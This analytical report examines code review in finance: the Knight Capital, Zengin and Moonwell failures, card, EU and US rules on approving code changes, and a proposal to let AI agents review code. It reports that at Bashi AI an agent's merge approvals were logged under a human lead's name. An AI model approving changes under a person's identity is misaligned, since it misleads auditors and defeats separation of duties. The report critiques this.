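Experiments with planted defects measure how often reviewers find a fault in the code they review, but they do not show whether financial firms' costliest faults are in code that anyone would have thought to review closely. Three well-documented failures help answer that question. They occurred at the American broker Knight Capital in August 2012, the Japanese interbank network Zengin in October 2023 and the cryptocurrency lending service Moonwell in February 2026.

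The same four questions apply to each failure: where the defect was, whether a list of sensitive modules would have covered it, who reviewed it, and which check would have caught it. People wrote the code at Knight and Zengin, so those two cases are not evidence of how often AI makes mistakes. Moonwell's faulty change lists an AI model as co-author.

### Knight Capital: an abandoned function starts trading

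In 2012, Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, took each customer's "parent" order and sent one or more smaller "child" orders to exchanges until the parent was filled. The fullest account of what went wrong is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the settlement order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

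The trouble began in 2003, when Knight stopped using a SMARS function called Power Peg but left it on the servers. Power Peg counted the shares traded for each parent order and stopped sending child orders when the count reached the order's total. In 2005, Knight moved the counting to an earlier point in the program and did not retest Power Peg, which would no longer stop when an order was filled. The defect did no harm for seven years because nothing called the function.

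In July 2012, Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. Its developers wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused Power Peg's flag, a marker on an order that switches a function on. On servers with the new code, the flag meant that an order belonged to the new programme, but on servers with the old code it still activated Power Peg. Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, and a technician missed one of the eight servers.

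Suppose a customer's order to buy 300 shares arrived with the flag on. Any of the seven updated servers would buy 300 shares and stop, but the eighth would buy 300 and then buy again, because it had no record of the first purchase. On 1 August, 212 orders reached Power Peg and led to 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, an average of nearly 19,000 per order.

The fault left Knight with about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies that it had not meant to buy, and unintended short positions of about $3.15 billion in 74 others. Knight lost more than $460 million on these positions, or about $10 million for every minute the fault lasted. The fault also affected other investors. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up more than half the volume.

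While the orders were still going out, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This rollback made the failure worse because the old version was unsafe. Orders with the flag kept arriving and now started Power Peg on those servers as well.

A list like Coinbase's, which grades whole repositories, would surely have put an order router near the top. A system that grades individual changes might not have flagged the 2005 edit, which rearranged existing code and broke only a function that nobody used. Vercel's classifier treats such refactoring as low-risk. Neither kind of grading would have covered the missed server, because copying a program to a server changes no code and creates no pull request.

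Lists also go out of date as the business changes. A federal rule required Knight to keep a written description of its risk controls, but the compliance department's September 2011 draft left out a trading group that generated a large share of the firm's orders. The description did not include the Lead Market Making desk until July 2012, although that desk had lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011 by basing live quotes on test data. After that loss, Knight fixed the one system involved but did not ask whether its other systems could also send bad orders.

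Nobody reviewed the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to do so. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have prevented the incident. In its findings, the SEC did not say whether a colleague had read the new code before installation. A code reviewer could have helped by asking what the reused flag would do on a server that still had the old program. If the developers had created a new flag, the eighth server would probably have ignored it.

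Knight had other chances to catch the fault. A retest in 2005 could have revealed that Power Peg no longer counted shares. From about 8:01 on the morning of the failure, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that referred to SMARS and contained the phrase "Power Peg disabled". The market opened at 9:30. Nobody acted on the emails, because Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them.

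Some checks could have limited the loss without anyone finding the defect. Knight had a limit on how far an order's price could differ from the market price, but it did not apply to the 212 orders, which had arrived before the opening. The limit would probably have helped little anyway, because the fault was in the number of orders, not their prices. The average trade was for only about 100 shares. Comparing the orders entering the router with those leaving it would have exposed the problem, but Knight had no such control.

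The unwanted shares also piled up in an account with a $2 million limit, which was not connected to anything that could stop trading. The positions eventually reached about $6,650 million. If they had grown at a steady rate, the account would have passed its limit after

(2 ÷ 6,650) × 45 × 60 ≈ 0.8 seconds.

The real figure was probably somewhat higher, because only one server was faulty at first. Even so, an automatic stop at that limit would have cut the loss to a tiny fraction of $460 million. Instead, Knight relied on a person watching a screen that did not display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy.

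The SEC announced in October 2013 that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the agency's first case under its rule on brokers' access to markets (SEC, 2013).

### Zengin: the program that prepared the tables

The Zengin system carries transfers between Japanese banks. Jiji Press' *Japan Zengin Interbank System to Postpone Revamp to May 2028* (2024) reports an average of 8.33 million transactions a day, worth about 14 trillion yen. Relay computers pass messages between each bank's systems and the centre of the network.

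Over the long weekend of 7 to 9 October 2023, 14 financial institutions on the Zengin network switched to a new model of relay computer. On the morning of 10 October, the relay computers at ten of them crashed, and their customers could not send money to other banks in real time. According to Jiji Press' *全銀ネットに報告命令へ システム障害で* (2023), this was the first major failure since the system opened in 1973, and it affected about 5 million incoming and outgoing transfers.

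Endo (遠藤, 2024), a professor at Shizuoka University who had earlier helped manage very large system projects at a Japanese bank, explains the cause in *全銀システム障害から学ぶＩＴレジリエンス確保の要諦*. All ten institutions used an optional function on the relay computers that added or checked the fee one bank pays another for handling a transfer. The relay computers looked up the fee in a table held in memory, but the table's index was corrupt, so each lookup produced an error.

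The program that built the index did not reserve enough memory for it, because the developers had not accounted for a new version of the operating system making the data larger. The defect was in an auxiliary program that only prepared data for the program that moved the money.

An example with invented numbers shows how testing can miss such a fault. Suppose the index has room for 9,600 bytes, enough for 1,200 entries of 8 bytes each, and the new operating system increases each entry to 12 bytes. A test with 600 entries needs 7,200 bytes and passes. The live system has 1,200 entries and needs 14,400 bytes, so a third of the index doesn't fit. Endo does not give the real sizes, but lists incomplete test data among the reasons nobody found the defect.

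Any list of sensitive modules would include the relay computers. A company that lists only code that handles payments would leave out the table-building program. The program belongs on the list if the test is whether payments stop when the code fails, but somebody has to trace that dependence first. The date function in the first section raises the same difficulty.

The project had reviewers, but Endo reports that the person who drew up the detailed design, including the extra memory, took no part in the programming and did not review how the programmers had carried out the design. A reviewer who didn't know about the extra memory would have seen a line reserving a plausible amount. Stripe partly closes this gap by having the engineer who requested a change read the result first.

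Several organisations also shared responsibility for the checks. The network's operator, Zengin-Net, had hired the technology company NTT Data, which used subcontractors. The Financial Services Agency's *金融機関のシステム障害に関する分析レポート* (2024), an annual analysis of system failures by Japan's financial regulator, criticises the client for not adequately checking how its contractor reviewed and tested the work. The regulator says the damaged table held bank names, while Endo describes an index to fee information. These are probably parts of the same dataset.

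The most direct check would have been to compare the finished table with the data used to build it. A short program could have done this before the network opened, and it would have caught the corruption whatever its cause. Endo names inadequate checking of the finished tables as a contributing cause. A test with enough real data would probably have exposed the fault too. Such a test was reasonable to expect, because the project also moved the relay computers from the banks' premises to the network's own centres.

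Even without finding the defect, Zengin-Net could have reduced its effect. It had relay computers in both Tokyo and Osaka so that one site could take over from the other, but it replaced the computers at both sites at the same time. If it had replaced them at one site first, the old computers at the other might have kept the transfers going.

The repair also went badly. It is hard to change payment code in a hurry just after learning that you misunderstood it. At 5 p.m. on 10 October, Zengin-Net decided to replace the lookup with fixed fees. This meant changing the program in many places, and the work was not finished by the next morning. At 1 p.m. on 11 October, Zengin-Net chose a simpler change that set every fee to zero, and service resumed on 12 October. Endo thinks service would probably have resumed a day earlier if Zengin-Net had chosen the simpler change at the start.

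Zengin-Net had backup routes, including file transfer and data carried on physical media, but the banks had not practised preparing their data for them. About 1.07 million of the roughly 3.15 million outgoing transfers over the two days were delayed. Unlike at Knight, the harm was mostly delay, although a late payment can be serious for someone buying a house that day. The permanent repair took until the first quarter of 2024. Zengin-Net has since postponed its next system by six months and plans to keep the old one running alongside it for a time.

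The Financial Services Agency also warns institutions not to rely too heavily on a system's past record. Zengin had gone fifty years without a major failure, but on earlier equipment and programs. The same caution applies to companies that review changes from a particular source less strictly because that source has caused no incidents so far.

### Moonwell: a missing multiplication

Moonwell is a lending protocol, a set of programs on a blockchain that lends cryptocurrency to anyone who deposits enough collateral. If the collateral becomes worth too little compared with the loan, anyone may repay part of the loan and take collateral worth slightly more in return. This is called liquidation, and automated bots compete to do it within seconds. The system works only if the protocol knows what the collateral is worth, which it learns from a price feed. (People in cryptocurrency call a price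 feed an "oracle", but it has nothing to do with a test oracle.)

One form of collateral was cbETH, a Coinbase token that represents a holding of ether, the currency of the Ethereum network. According to Rekt's *Moonwell*, the protocol put proposal MIP-X43 into effect at 6:01 p.m. UTC on 15 February 2026. Catenaa's *Moonwell Oracle Error Triggers $1.8M Bad Debt* (2026), which reports Moonwell's own account, says the proposal turned on new price-feed programs for the protocol's main markets on two networks, Base and Optimism.

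Price feeds commonly quote cbETH in ether, so finding its value in dollars takes two numbers:

dollars per cbETH = (ether per cbETH) × (dollars per ether).

One cbETH was worth about 1.12 ether, or about $2,200, which implies an ether price of about $1,960. The protocol should have multiplied 1.12 by the ether price to get the dollar value of cbETH. The new configuration left out this step, so the protocol valued cbETH at $1.12, too low by a factor of nearly 2,000.

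A borrower might have deposited 10 cbETH, worth $22,000, and borrowed $11,000 against it. Under the new configuration the protocol valued the deposit at $11.20, so the loan appeared to have almost no collateral. A bot could repay about $11 of the loan and take all ten tokens, leaving about $10,990 of debt with no collateral. This is called bad debt, because a borrower who has already lost the collateral has little reason to repay.

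Moonwell reported about $1.78 million of bad debt and the liquidation of 1,096.317 cbETH. According to a later compensation proposal described by The Cryptonomist (2026), about 181 borrowers on Base also lost about $2.68 million. The proposal calculated each loss as the value of the collateral taken minus the debt repaid at the time of liquidation.

Adding the two figures would probably count some of the money twice. In the example above, this method gives the borrower a loss of about $21,990, but the borrower still has the $11,000 loan, which the protocol counts as bad debt. The borrowers' reported losses also exceed the total value of the liquidated tokens, about $2.41 million at $2,200 each. The proposal may have used a different price or counted liquidations that the first figure left out.

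Moonwell noticed the problem quickly. According to Rekt, it cut the protocol's caps after four minutes but could not correct the price feed until after a five-day vote and a compulsory delay. Such delays exist partly to stop someone from slipping in a harmful change.

A price feed that determines when a lender may seize collateral belongs on any list of sensitive modules. But the mistake was in how the change combined existing feeds, which is closer to configuration than to programming. A company that applies its list only to program code could miss such a change. A grader that reads the description of a change could also misjudge one like MIP-X43, which looked like a routine upgrade.

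Holders of Moonwell's token approved the change through the protocol's governance process, in which they vote on proposals. Voters mostly decide whether they want a change, and few are likely to check its arithmetic. Rekt asks who is responsible when people approve AI-written code without understanding it. The question is fair, but the failure alone does not prove that nobody read the code carefully, because missing code is easy to overlook, like the line whose absence doubled the shipping charge in the experiment by Fregnan and colleagues.

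Moonwell could have caught this error by comparing each token's price in the new feed with its price in the old one before switching, which requires no knowledge of the code. A rule to reject any difference of more than 10% would have stopped a fall from $2,200 to $1.12. An invariant test on prices could apply the same idea after the switch.

A similar rule would have helped three months earlier. *Moonwell accrues almost $3.7 million of bad debt after oracle malfunction*, an entry on Web3 Is Going Just Great, a site that records cryptocurrency failures, describes how a price feed in November 2025 valued one wrsETH token at about 1.65 million ether, or $5.8 billion. Within 30 seconds, an attacker was borrowing against the false price. The false price came from the feed, so a reviewer of Moonwell's code could have found only that a check was missing. Rekt counts three price-feed failures at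 Moonwell in a little over four months, which left about $7.8 million of bad debt in total.

### Did the AI or the checking fail at Moonwell?

The commit (a saved set of changes within a pull request) that introduced the fault lists Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 as a co-author, so many accounts treat the loss as an AI failure. The OECD's *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, classes it as one because an AI system helped write the code. An AI system also wrote the entry's summary, and the OECD notes that the database does not represent its official views.

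The other reading is that review and testing failed. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration* is more cautious about the AI's role, describing the pull requests as "at least partially developed by an AI tool". The credit line shows only that somebody used the model for this commit, not what they asked for or whether the model or the person left out the multiplication. If a developer requested a feed for "the cbETH price" without specifying the currency, the model may have followed the request exactly.

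The second reading has better support. People also forget to convert units, and the same omission by a human would have caused the same loss. Moonwell had already lost more in November through a bad price that had no reported connection to AI. It still had no effective check on prices in February, so the faulty line led to a loss of over a million dollars.

The first reading may still be partly true. A developer who works out a price by hand has to think about each step, while one who accepts a finished block of code from a model may not. If the same model also wrote the tests, it could have repeated its mistake there by setting the expected price at $1.12. The credit line cannot show whether either happened. Researchers would need to compare many similar changes made with and without AI to find out whether it makes this kind of error more likely.

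### How common such failures are

One documented failure is enough to show that something can happen. The Zengin failure shows that code that doesn't handle payments can still stop them. The Knight failure shows that a firm can be at risk even if somebody has read every line it changes, because the missed server was not a code change.

These three cases cannot show how often such failures happen. They are included because the losses were large, detailed accounts exist, and each failure began in an unexpected place. Regulators rarely write reports about ledger bugs that cost a few thousand dollars, or about deployments where a second technician noticed in time that a server had been missed. Anyone who used these cases to estimate how many serious defects arise in dormant code or configuration would get far too high a figure.

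Data from Japan's Financial Services Agency are closer to a base rate than individual cases are. Japanese financial institutions, including banks, brokers, insurers, payment firms and cryptocurrency exchanges, reported about 1,900 system failures between April 2023 and March 2024. Software faults and "management and human factors" together accounted for about 70% of those with a known cause. The institutions classified the failures themselves, so the split between the two categories is probably rough.

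Some of the incidents behind these totals resemble the cases above. In some, reviewers worked from an incomplete set of concerns and missed program errors that sent transfers twice or used the wrong accounts. In others, people worked alone on live systems with nobody to check the result, like Knight's technician. At one institution, a worker switched off the cash machines' power after finishing a test, which was not in the written procedure. All of the machines were out of service for many hours the next day.

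A configuration can also become dangerous when the system around it changes. A securities firm built a service on the assumption that it would never be connected to the internet. A later addition did connect it, and nobody reviewed the new arrangement thoroughly enough to notice that a remote-access function was open. Attackers got in and infected a customer's system with ransomware.

These reports make it unlikely that the failures at Knight and Zengin were freak events, but they do not give a failure rate, because the regulator does not report how many changes the institutions made. It also does not separate sensitive modules from other code, or machine-written code from human-written code, so its totals cannot be used to calculate s, the share of defects in unreviewed code.

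A payment company could estimate s from its own records. For each past incident, it would check whether the change that caused it would have gone to a reviewer under the list of sensitive modules in use on the day of the change. If 12 of 60 incidents had begun outside the list, the estimate would be 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 12% to 32%. The company should count faulty installations and configuration changes separately, because adding modules to the list would not have prevented a failure like Knight's.

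## What payment card, European and American rules require of a code change

In its order against Knight Capital, the SEC noted that the firm had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the installation. The rules now in force for payment companies, exchanges and clearing houses also deal mainly with procedures. They require firms to control changes to their systems and keep evidence of doing so, but are less specific about who has to read the code.

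Suppose an AI agent at a payment processor changes how the company calculates refunds. The tests pass, a second agent approves the pull request, and the change goes live without a person reading it. Whether this breaks a rule depends on whether the rule requires a person to read the code or to approve the change. These are separate duties, since a manager can approve code without reading it.

### Payment cards

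The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) applies to every organisation that stores, processes or transmits cardholder data, according to Accenture's *PCI-DSS v4.0*. It is a private standard that merchants and processors accept through contracts with banks and card networks. Its rules on custom software cover programs on systems that hold card data or connect to systems that do, including programs that only staff use. The rules would normally cover refund code, but might not cover a help page on separate machines.

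Requirement 6.2.3 of the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (June 2024) obliges a company to review custom software and correct any problems it finds before release. The review must check the code against secure coding guidelines and look for both existing and emerging vulnerabilities. A note to the requirement allows "either manual or automated processes", or a mixture, so a company can comply without any person reading the code. The council may have been thinking of scanning programs that search for known weaknesses, but the note does not exclude language models.

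Requirement 6.2.3.1 adds conditions that apply only to manual reviews. The reviewer must be an individual other than the "originating code author" and must know about secure coding and review techniques. Management must also approve the change before release, and the approver must be an individual formally accountable for releases who is neither the author nor the reviewer. A human-written change therefore needs three people.

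Machine-written code makes that count uncertain because the requirement does not define who the author of such code is. If the agent is the author, the engineer who gave it the task can be the reviewer, and two people are enough. But an engineer who misunderstood the task will probably miss the same misunderstanding in the code, which defeats the purpose of having someone else review it. At Stripe, the engineer who started the agent reads its work, and a colleague then reviews it. If the engineer counts as the author, manual review under PCI DSS would require a third person to approve the release.

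A team that requires one human reviewer, as Coinbase Wallet does, would also need a second person if it relied on manual review of code that handles card data. It could avoid this by relying on its agents for the review and counting the one person as the approver.

The standard thus requires more of a company whose staff review the code than of one that uses only machines to review it. Its guidance describes review as tiring, recommends reviewing small amounts of code at a time, and suggests monitoring reviewers' workload, but a company can ignore this advice without breaching the standard.

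Requirement 6.5.1 sets the approval rules for every change to a production system. A company must record the reason for the change and its effect on security, test the change, and have a way to return to a secure state. It also needs "documented change approval by authorized parties". "Parties" is vaguer than "individuals", the word used in the rule on manual reviewers, and could conceivably include an AI agent. The guidance beside the requirement suggests otherwise, since it recommends approval by individuals with the authority and knowledge to understand the change.

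Under Requirement 6.5.4, companies must separate roles between testing and production so that only reviewed and approved changes go live. The council's reason, as described in the first section, is that two people would have to collude to hide a fraud. Two agents do not provide that protection if one engineer can instruct both.

The PCI Security Standards Council's *AI Principles* (Jamieson, 2025) advise companies not to let AI systems give management-level approvals, because these systems "cannot accept or take on responsibility". The principles allow AI to write, test and deploy software, but advise against automating the whole process from creation to deployment. A person should remain responsible for the process, and the company should log what the AI does, including its instructions and reasoning if possible.

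The advice allows an AI system to supply information for an approval decision and to act once a person has made it. That person could approve each action separately or give a blanket approval, depending on the company's risk analysis. The council gives the example of installing software patches. A blanket approval for an agent to rewrite refund calculations would be much harder to defend.

In the refund case, PCI DSS does not require a human to read the change. Approval by a second agent goes against the council's advice, but that advice is not binding, and the standard leaves the matter open. A processor could make a dispute with its assessor less likely by having a named manager approve the agents' changes, but this would not help find a double refund unless the manager read them.

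Even a careful review under PCI DSS might miss the double refund, because the standard exists to protect card data and refunding a shopper twice exposes no card numbers. The fault becomes a security matter if someone can repeat refund requests to steal money, since the standard also requires companies to guard against attacks on business logic. A reviewer working through a list of common vulnerabilities could easily overlook that kind of attack.

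### European Union

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a European Union law, has applied since January 2025 to most of the financial sector, including banks, payment companies, trading venues, clearing houses and cryptocurrency firms. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024) sets out the detailed rules on software. According to Cyber Compliance Watch, some firms, such as small investment firms and certain exempted payment institutions, follow a simplified version of the rules with fewer requirements.

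Article 16 requires firms to test and approve all their systems before use and after maintenance. The amount of testing must match the importance of the business process. The tests must verify that a system performs as intended, which is a broader aim than that of PCI DSS. A refund program that pays twice does not meet this requirement, even if no attacker can exploit it.

Article 16 also requires "source code reviews covering both static and dynamic testing". Static testing examines code without running it, dynamic testing runs it, and software commonly does both. A firm must identify vulnerabilities and anomalies in the code, draw up a plan to deal with them and monitor the plan's progress. The article does not mention the author of the code or require a human reader, so a firm could probably assign the review in the refund case to an agent.

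Article 16 also covers code that a firm's engineers may never see. Where feasible, firms must analyse and test open-source code before putting it into production. This applies to dependency upgrades like those Stripe's agents perform. The article also covers systems developed by staff outside the technology department, such as a payment tool that a product manager builds with an agent, though firms may take a risk-based approach to these systems.

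Article 17 requires firms to ensure "the independence of the functions that approve changes" from those that request and implement them. It applies to all changes to software, hardware, systems and security settings. Knight's installation on eight servers would have counted as such a change.

Article 17 has no exemption for small changes, and according to the regulation's preamble, changes carry risks "regardless of their scale". A European bank that wanted to copy Vercel's policy would need independent approval for a new button colour as well as for a change to its ledger. It could still examine the button less closely, because the regulation takes a firm's size and risks into account and neither article prescribes how long an approver must spend on a change.

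The refund case depends on the word "functions", which probably means roles or units within the firm. If the payments team runs both agents and can edit the approving agent's instructions, it controls the request, the code and the approval, and calling the second agent a reviewer does not make it independent. The firm has a better case if its risk department owns the approving agent, sets its criteria and is the only group that can change them. Article 17 leaves open whether software can perform the approving function.

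Ordinary peer review raises the same difficulty. A colleague who reviews the change is a different individual from the author, which would satisfy PCI DSS. But if both belong to the team that requested and built the change, a strict European supervisor could say that the same function also approved it. Firms whose teams review their own members' work may therefore need a further approval step in Europe, whether or not they use AI.

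Article 21 also requires firms to limit shared accounts and to ensure that users can be identified at all times for what they do in the firm's systems. Bashi AI's records could not have met that requirement, because GitHub recorded an agent's approvals as the technical lead's. A European firm should give any agent that approves changes its own account.

In an emergency, firms may put a change into production first and assess and approve it afterwards, provided they have procedures and safeguards for doing so. If an agent noticed at night that the processor was paying refunds twice, it could install a fix before anyone had approved that particular change. The Zengin network's first repair attempt shows why the later assessment matters, since engineers working in a hurry chose the harder of two fixes.

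After significant changes, clearing houses and securities depositories must also test their systems under simulated stress. Clearing houses must involve their members and clients in these tests where appropriate. These outsiders may find a fault that the firm's own staff and agents would not have thought to test for.

### United States

*Regulation SCI* (eCFR, 2014), short for Systems Compliance and Integrity, is the SEC's rule for the main computer systems of the American securities markets. It applies to stock exchanges, registered clearing agencies, a few other bodies such as those that combine market data, and large private trading venues, including any that handled at least 1% of the average daily dollar volume in listed shares in four of the previous six months. It does not cover card processors, or brokers like Knight unless they run such a venue.

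Most of the rule's requirements concern systems with a direct role in routing orders, trading, clearing and settling trades, supplying market data, or regulating and monitoring the market. This is in effect a legal list of sensitive modules, with the same weakness as other such lists. A program that only prepares tables for a settlement system, like the one that failed at Zengin, might or might not count as supporting settlement "directly".

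The refund case does not fit this rule well. A stock exchange might refund a fee to a broker, but billing is not on the list, so the rule probably would not cover the refund code. A closer equivalent is a clearing agency where one agent changes how the code calculates the collateral to return to a member, and a second agent approves the change.

Regulation SCI requires the clearing agency to test the change before it goes live and to have a system of internal controls over changes. It does not require anyone to read the code, and its rules on changes do not contain the words "author" or "independent". The regulation neither forbids nor expressly allows the second agent's approval.

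The decision depends instead on whether the agency's written policies are "reasonably designed". For policies on matters such as security and capacity, an agency can meet that test by following current standards from a government body or another widely recognised organisation. It cannot meet the test this way for the policies that control changes. An agency that let agents approve collateral calculations might therefore learn whether its policy was reasonable only when the SEC examined it, possibly after a failure.

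Individual employees have more protection. An employee who carries out their duties under the policies, and has no reasonable cause to think those policies defective, does not count as having aided a breach of the compliance rules. An engineer who let agents approve a change, as the policy allowed, could rely on this protection, but the agency would still be responsible.

Regulation SCI does require human judgement once a year, when "objective personnel" with appropriate experience must assess the risks to the agency's systems and the design and effectiveness of its controls, including how it develops software. They could conclude that approval by agents is a weak control. But they have no duty to read individual changes, so the collateral calculation could run for months before anyone questioned how it was approved.

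### What an examiner sees

All three sets of rules leave a trail of documents, but examiners receive different parts of it.

| Rules | Who examines the firm | Evidence about code changes |
|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS | An outside assessor each year for the largest merchants | Written procedures, interviews with staff, and a selection of recent changes with their records |
| DORA and Regulation 2024/1774 | The national financial supervisor | Policies and procedures, records of each change's purpose, scope and expected outcome, and a report on the firm's review of its risk framework |
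| Regulation SCI | The SEC | Quarterly reports of material changes, a report of the annual review, and records of changes on request |

A merchant's size affects how closely it is assessed. Software Secured's *PCI DSS Pentesting Guide* describes Visa's widely used thresholds, under which a merchant with more than six million transactions a year has an annual on-site assessment. Smaller merchants can often assess themselves with a questionnaire.

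A PCI assessor who visits a company traces recent changes back to their approvals. This works well for finding a procedure that nobody follows but poorly for finding occasional lapses. If 1% of a company's changes had no review and the assessor looked at 25 chosen at random, the chance of seeing none of the unreviewed ones would be

0.99²⁵ ≈ 78%.

False records are a bigger problem than small samples. At Bashi AI, 71 of the 263 merges that needed a second person's approval had only an agent's, recorded under the technical lead's name. A random sample of 25 would have contained about seven of these merges, but an assessor could have examined all 263 without noticing from the approval records that anything was wrong.

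The quarterly reports that exchanges file with the SEC cover material changes that are complete, under way or planned for the next quarter. Each exchange sets its own criteria for what is material, provided they are reasonable. An exchange that made 10,000 changes a week, as Block appears to, would make 130,000 a quarter and describe a small fraction of them to the SEC. Exchanges file these reports on the SEC's *Form SCI*, which they also use to submit reports of their annual reviews.

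An exchange must notify the SEC immediately if a covered system suffers a significant disruption or unauthorised entry, or breaches the rules, and must follow up in writing within 24 hours. It can report minor disruptions and intrusions in a quarterly summary. These reports could help the SEC notice an exchange whose agents keep approving faulty changes, but only after the faults have reached production.

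An approval record also shows little about how carefully someone reviewed the change. The log can show the same name and time whether the reviewer spent an hour on a ledger change or approved it unread. PCI assessors interview staff as well as reading records, so they may find a reviewer who cannot explain what they approved. But neither PCI DSS nor the European and American rules require a firm to measure what share of defects its reviewers catch.

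### Why SOC 2 does not settle the matter

Vercel and Intercom both say their use of AI to approve changes is compatible with SOC 2, a voluntary standard for service companies' controls over matters such as security. A company describes its own controls, and an outside auditor tests them against fairly general criteria. Business customers often ask for the auditor's report before they trust a supplier with their data.

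Phamous and colleagues write that Vercel kept its SOC 2 compliance throughout the trial. In their view, compliance frameworks require a company to authorise, document, test and approve its changes consistently, but do not specifically require another engineer to read them. They also argue that the classifier improved the evidence. Reviewers used to approve many changes without comment, but every change now has a written risk assessment.

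Phamous and colleagues' reading of SOC 2 is plausible, and an explanation is more useful to an auditor than an approval click alone. But the assessment only explains why a change seemed low-risk, and the code could still be wrong. Under PCI DSS, a company would still need a review that looked for vulnerabilities, and Vercel's label alone is not such a review. Phamous and colleagues also do not name an auditor who accepted the new process.

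Before expanding its automated review system, Intercom worked with its auditor, Schellman, to confirm that the reviews and the evidence from them met the requirements of SOC 2 and several other frameworks. The company records each AI approval together with the review comments, test results and merge. The engineer who ships the change remains accountable and must watch it go live. This is good reason to think that an auditor can accept machine approval as a control, although the account comes from Intercom, not Schellman.

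Separation of duties depends on who approves a change. PCI DSS requires a manual reviewer to be someone other than the author, and the European regulation requires the approving function to be independent. An approval by the wrong party breaches these rules even if it is fully logged. Intercom argues that an auditor should expect the same evidence whoever approved the change: "The 'who' may change, but the 'what' doesn't." That is reasonable for a framework that lets a company choose its controls, but it does not apply to separation of duties.

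A SOC 2 report also does not bind financial supervisors or PCI assessors, who apply their own requirements. The frameworks Intercom names do not include PCI DSS, DORA or Regulation SCI. A regulated firm could use a SOC 2 report as evidence that its logs are reliable and its process works as described, but it would still have to show that the process satisfies the relevant rule.

### What supervisors have said about machine-written code

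Financial supervisors have published a good deal about AI since 2025 but little about reviewing the code it writes. Germany's supervisor, BaFin, has been among the more specific, and on 18 December 2025 it issued guidance to help firms, mainly banks and insurers, apply DORA to their use of AI (Regulation Tomorrow, *BaFin issues guidance on ICT risks associated with the use of AI*). The guidance explains existing law and adds no requirement for human review.

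Jones Day's *BaFin's Expectations for ICT Risk Management and the Use of AI* (2026) reports that firms should apply strong development, change-control and documentation standards when they build AI systems, even outside the main technology department. It also reports that they should pay particular attention to AI-assisted code generation, which may introduce hidden dependencies or vulnerabilities. Hidden dependencies are especially a problem for risk-based review, as the date function in the first section shows.

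BaFin also regards source code review as essential, along with tests of individual parts and of how they work together, according to QA Financial's *Europe's AI testing rules tighten as BaFin frames GenAI as resilience risk*. That passage is about checking AI systems, such as a program that assesses loans, and does not directly address refund code that an AI agent wrote. Even if it did, the European regulation allows source code review to be automated.

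In July 2026 the Bank of England warned that better AI would probably require financial firms to update their software more often, and that these updates could disrupt services (Milliken and Seers, *Bank of England sees growing risks to financial stability from AI*). The trade body UK Finance (2026) adds that AI could shorten the time firms have to deal with vulnerabilities. A bank may then have to choose between installing a fix with less review and leaving a known weakness open while people read the fix.

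Milliken and Seers quote Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, as saying that it is "unlikely to be realistic" to keep a human in the loop for everything AI agents do. Her remark suggests that the bank may not insist on a person for every step, but she was speaking about autonomous agents in general and was not giving banks permission to let agents approve code. The bank and its supervisory arm, the Prudential Regulation Authority, plan to consult on how firms manage technology risk.

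Singapore's advice on coding tools consists mostly of examples. The Monetary Authority of Singapore published a toolkit for managing AI risk in March 2026. Singapore Law Watch's *MAS launches AI risk toolkit for financial institutions* describes one of the toolkit's cases, a coding assistant called CodeBuddy that was introduced in phases with human oversight and strict data controls. Rajah & Tann Asia's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management* reports that a committee of the country's banking association published a handbook on safeguards for generative AI four days after the toolkit, and that code generation is one of the two uses the handbook covers in detail.

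On 7 October 2026, the authority followed these with formal guidelines on AI risk. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including agents, so they should cover a bank's coding agents. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* gives October 2027 as the start date for the rules on oversight and October 2028 for the rules on controls over an AI system's life cycle.

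American supervisors have been less specific. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said on 1 May 2026 that advances in AI required updated approaches to supervision, according to PYMNTS's *Vibe Coding Breaks Into Banking Before Regulators Can React*, but she was commenting on AI in general. The SEC does not appear to have explained how Regulation SCI applies when an agent writes or approves a change.

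Companies are reorganising without waiting for such guidance. PYMNTS reports that when Coinbase cut 14% of its staff on 5 May, Armstrong said that nontechnical teams were now putting code into production. He also planned to try "one person teams" that combine the work of engineer, designer and product manager. That person would request a change, direct the agent that wrote it and judge the result. To meet the European rule on independent approval, the firm would need someone outside the team to approve every change.

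## The proposal to replace human reviewers with independent AI agents

The rules in the previous section mostly do not require a person to read code, so a firm could leave much of the reading to machines. Martin Monperrus, a computer scientist at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, argues in *The End of Code Review* (June 2026) that software teams should do this for most changes. The paper contains no new experiment, so it relies on the research it cites.

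### The argument and its evidence

One of Monperrus's premises is that people rubber-stamp machine-written code because it looks plausible, the tests pass, and real scrutiny takes more effort than reviewers will give. Monperrus cites a 2015 paper about code review at Microsoft, which cannot show how people treat an agent's work because it was written years before coding agents existed. The study of habituation described earlier is better evidence, although its reviewers had become more lenient but had not stopped checking.

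Another premise is that human review cannot keep up with the volume of code. Monperrus cites a 2023 study of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, but Meta's more recent figures support the point much better.

Monperrus also claims that AI reviewers find defects at least as well as people do, at lower cost, and cites review systems from 2022 and 2023 as evidence. Monperrus adds that agents now solve more than 80% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a test in which they fix reported problems in open-source software. But this test does not measure whether agents can find defects that no one has reported, as a reviewer must.

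The paper concludes that an independent agent should review code written by AI agents, with people stepping in only when the reviewing agent is uncertain or the change crosses a set risk threshold. Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture, and regulated code for which a named person is legally accountable. At an exchange or payment company, those exceptions could cover the matching engine, the ledger and key storage. In finance, the proposal is therefore close to risk-based review, except that an agent reviews the changes people don't.

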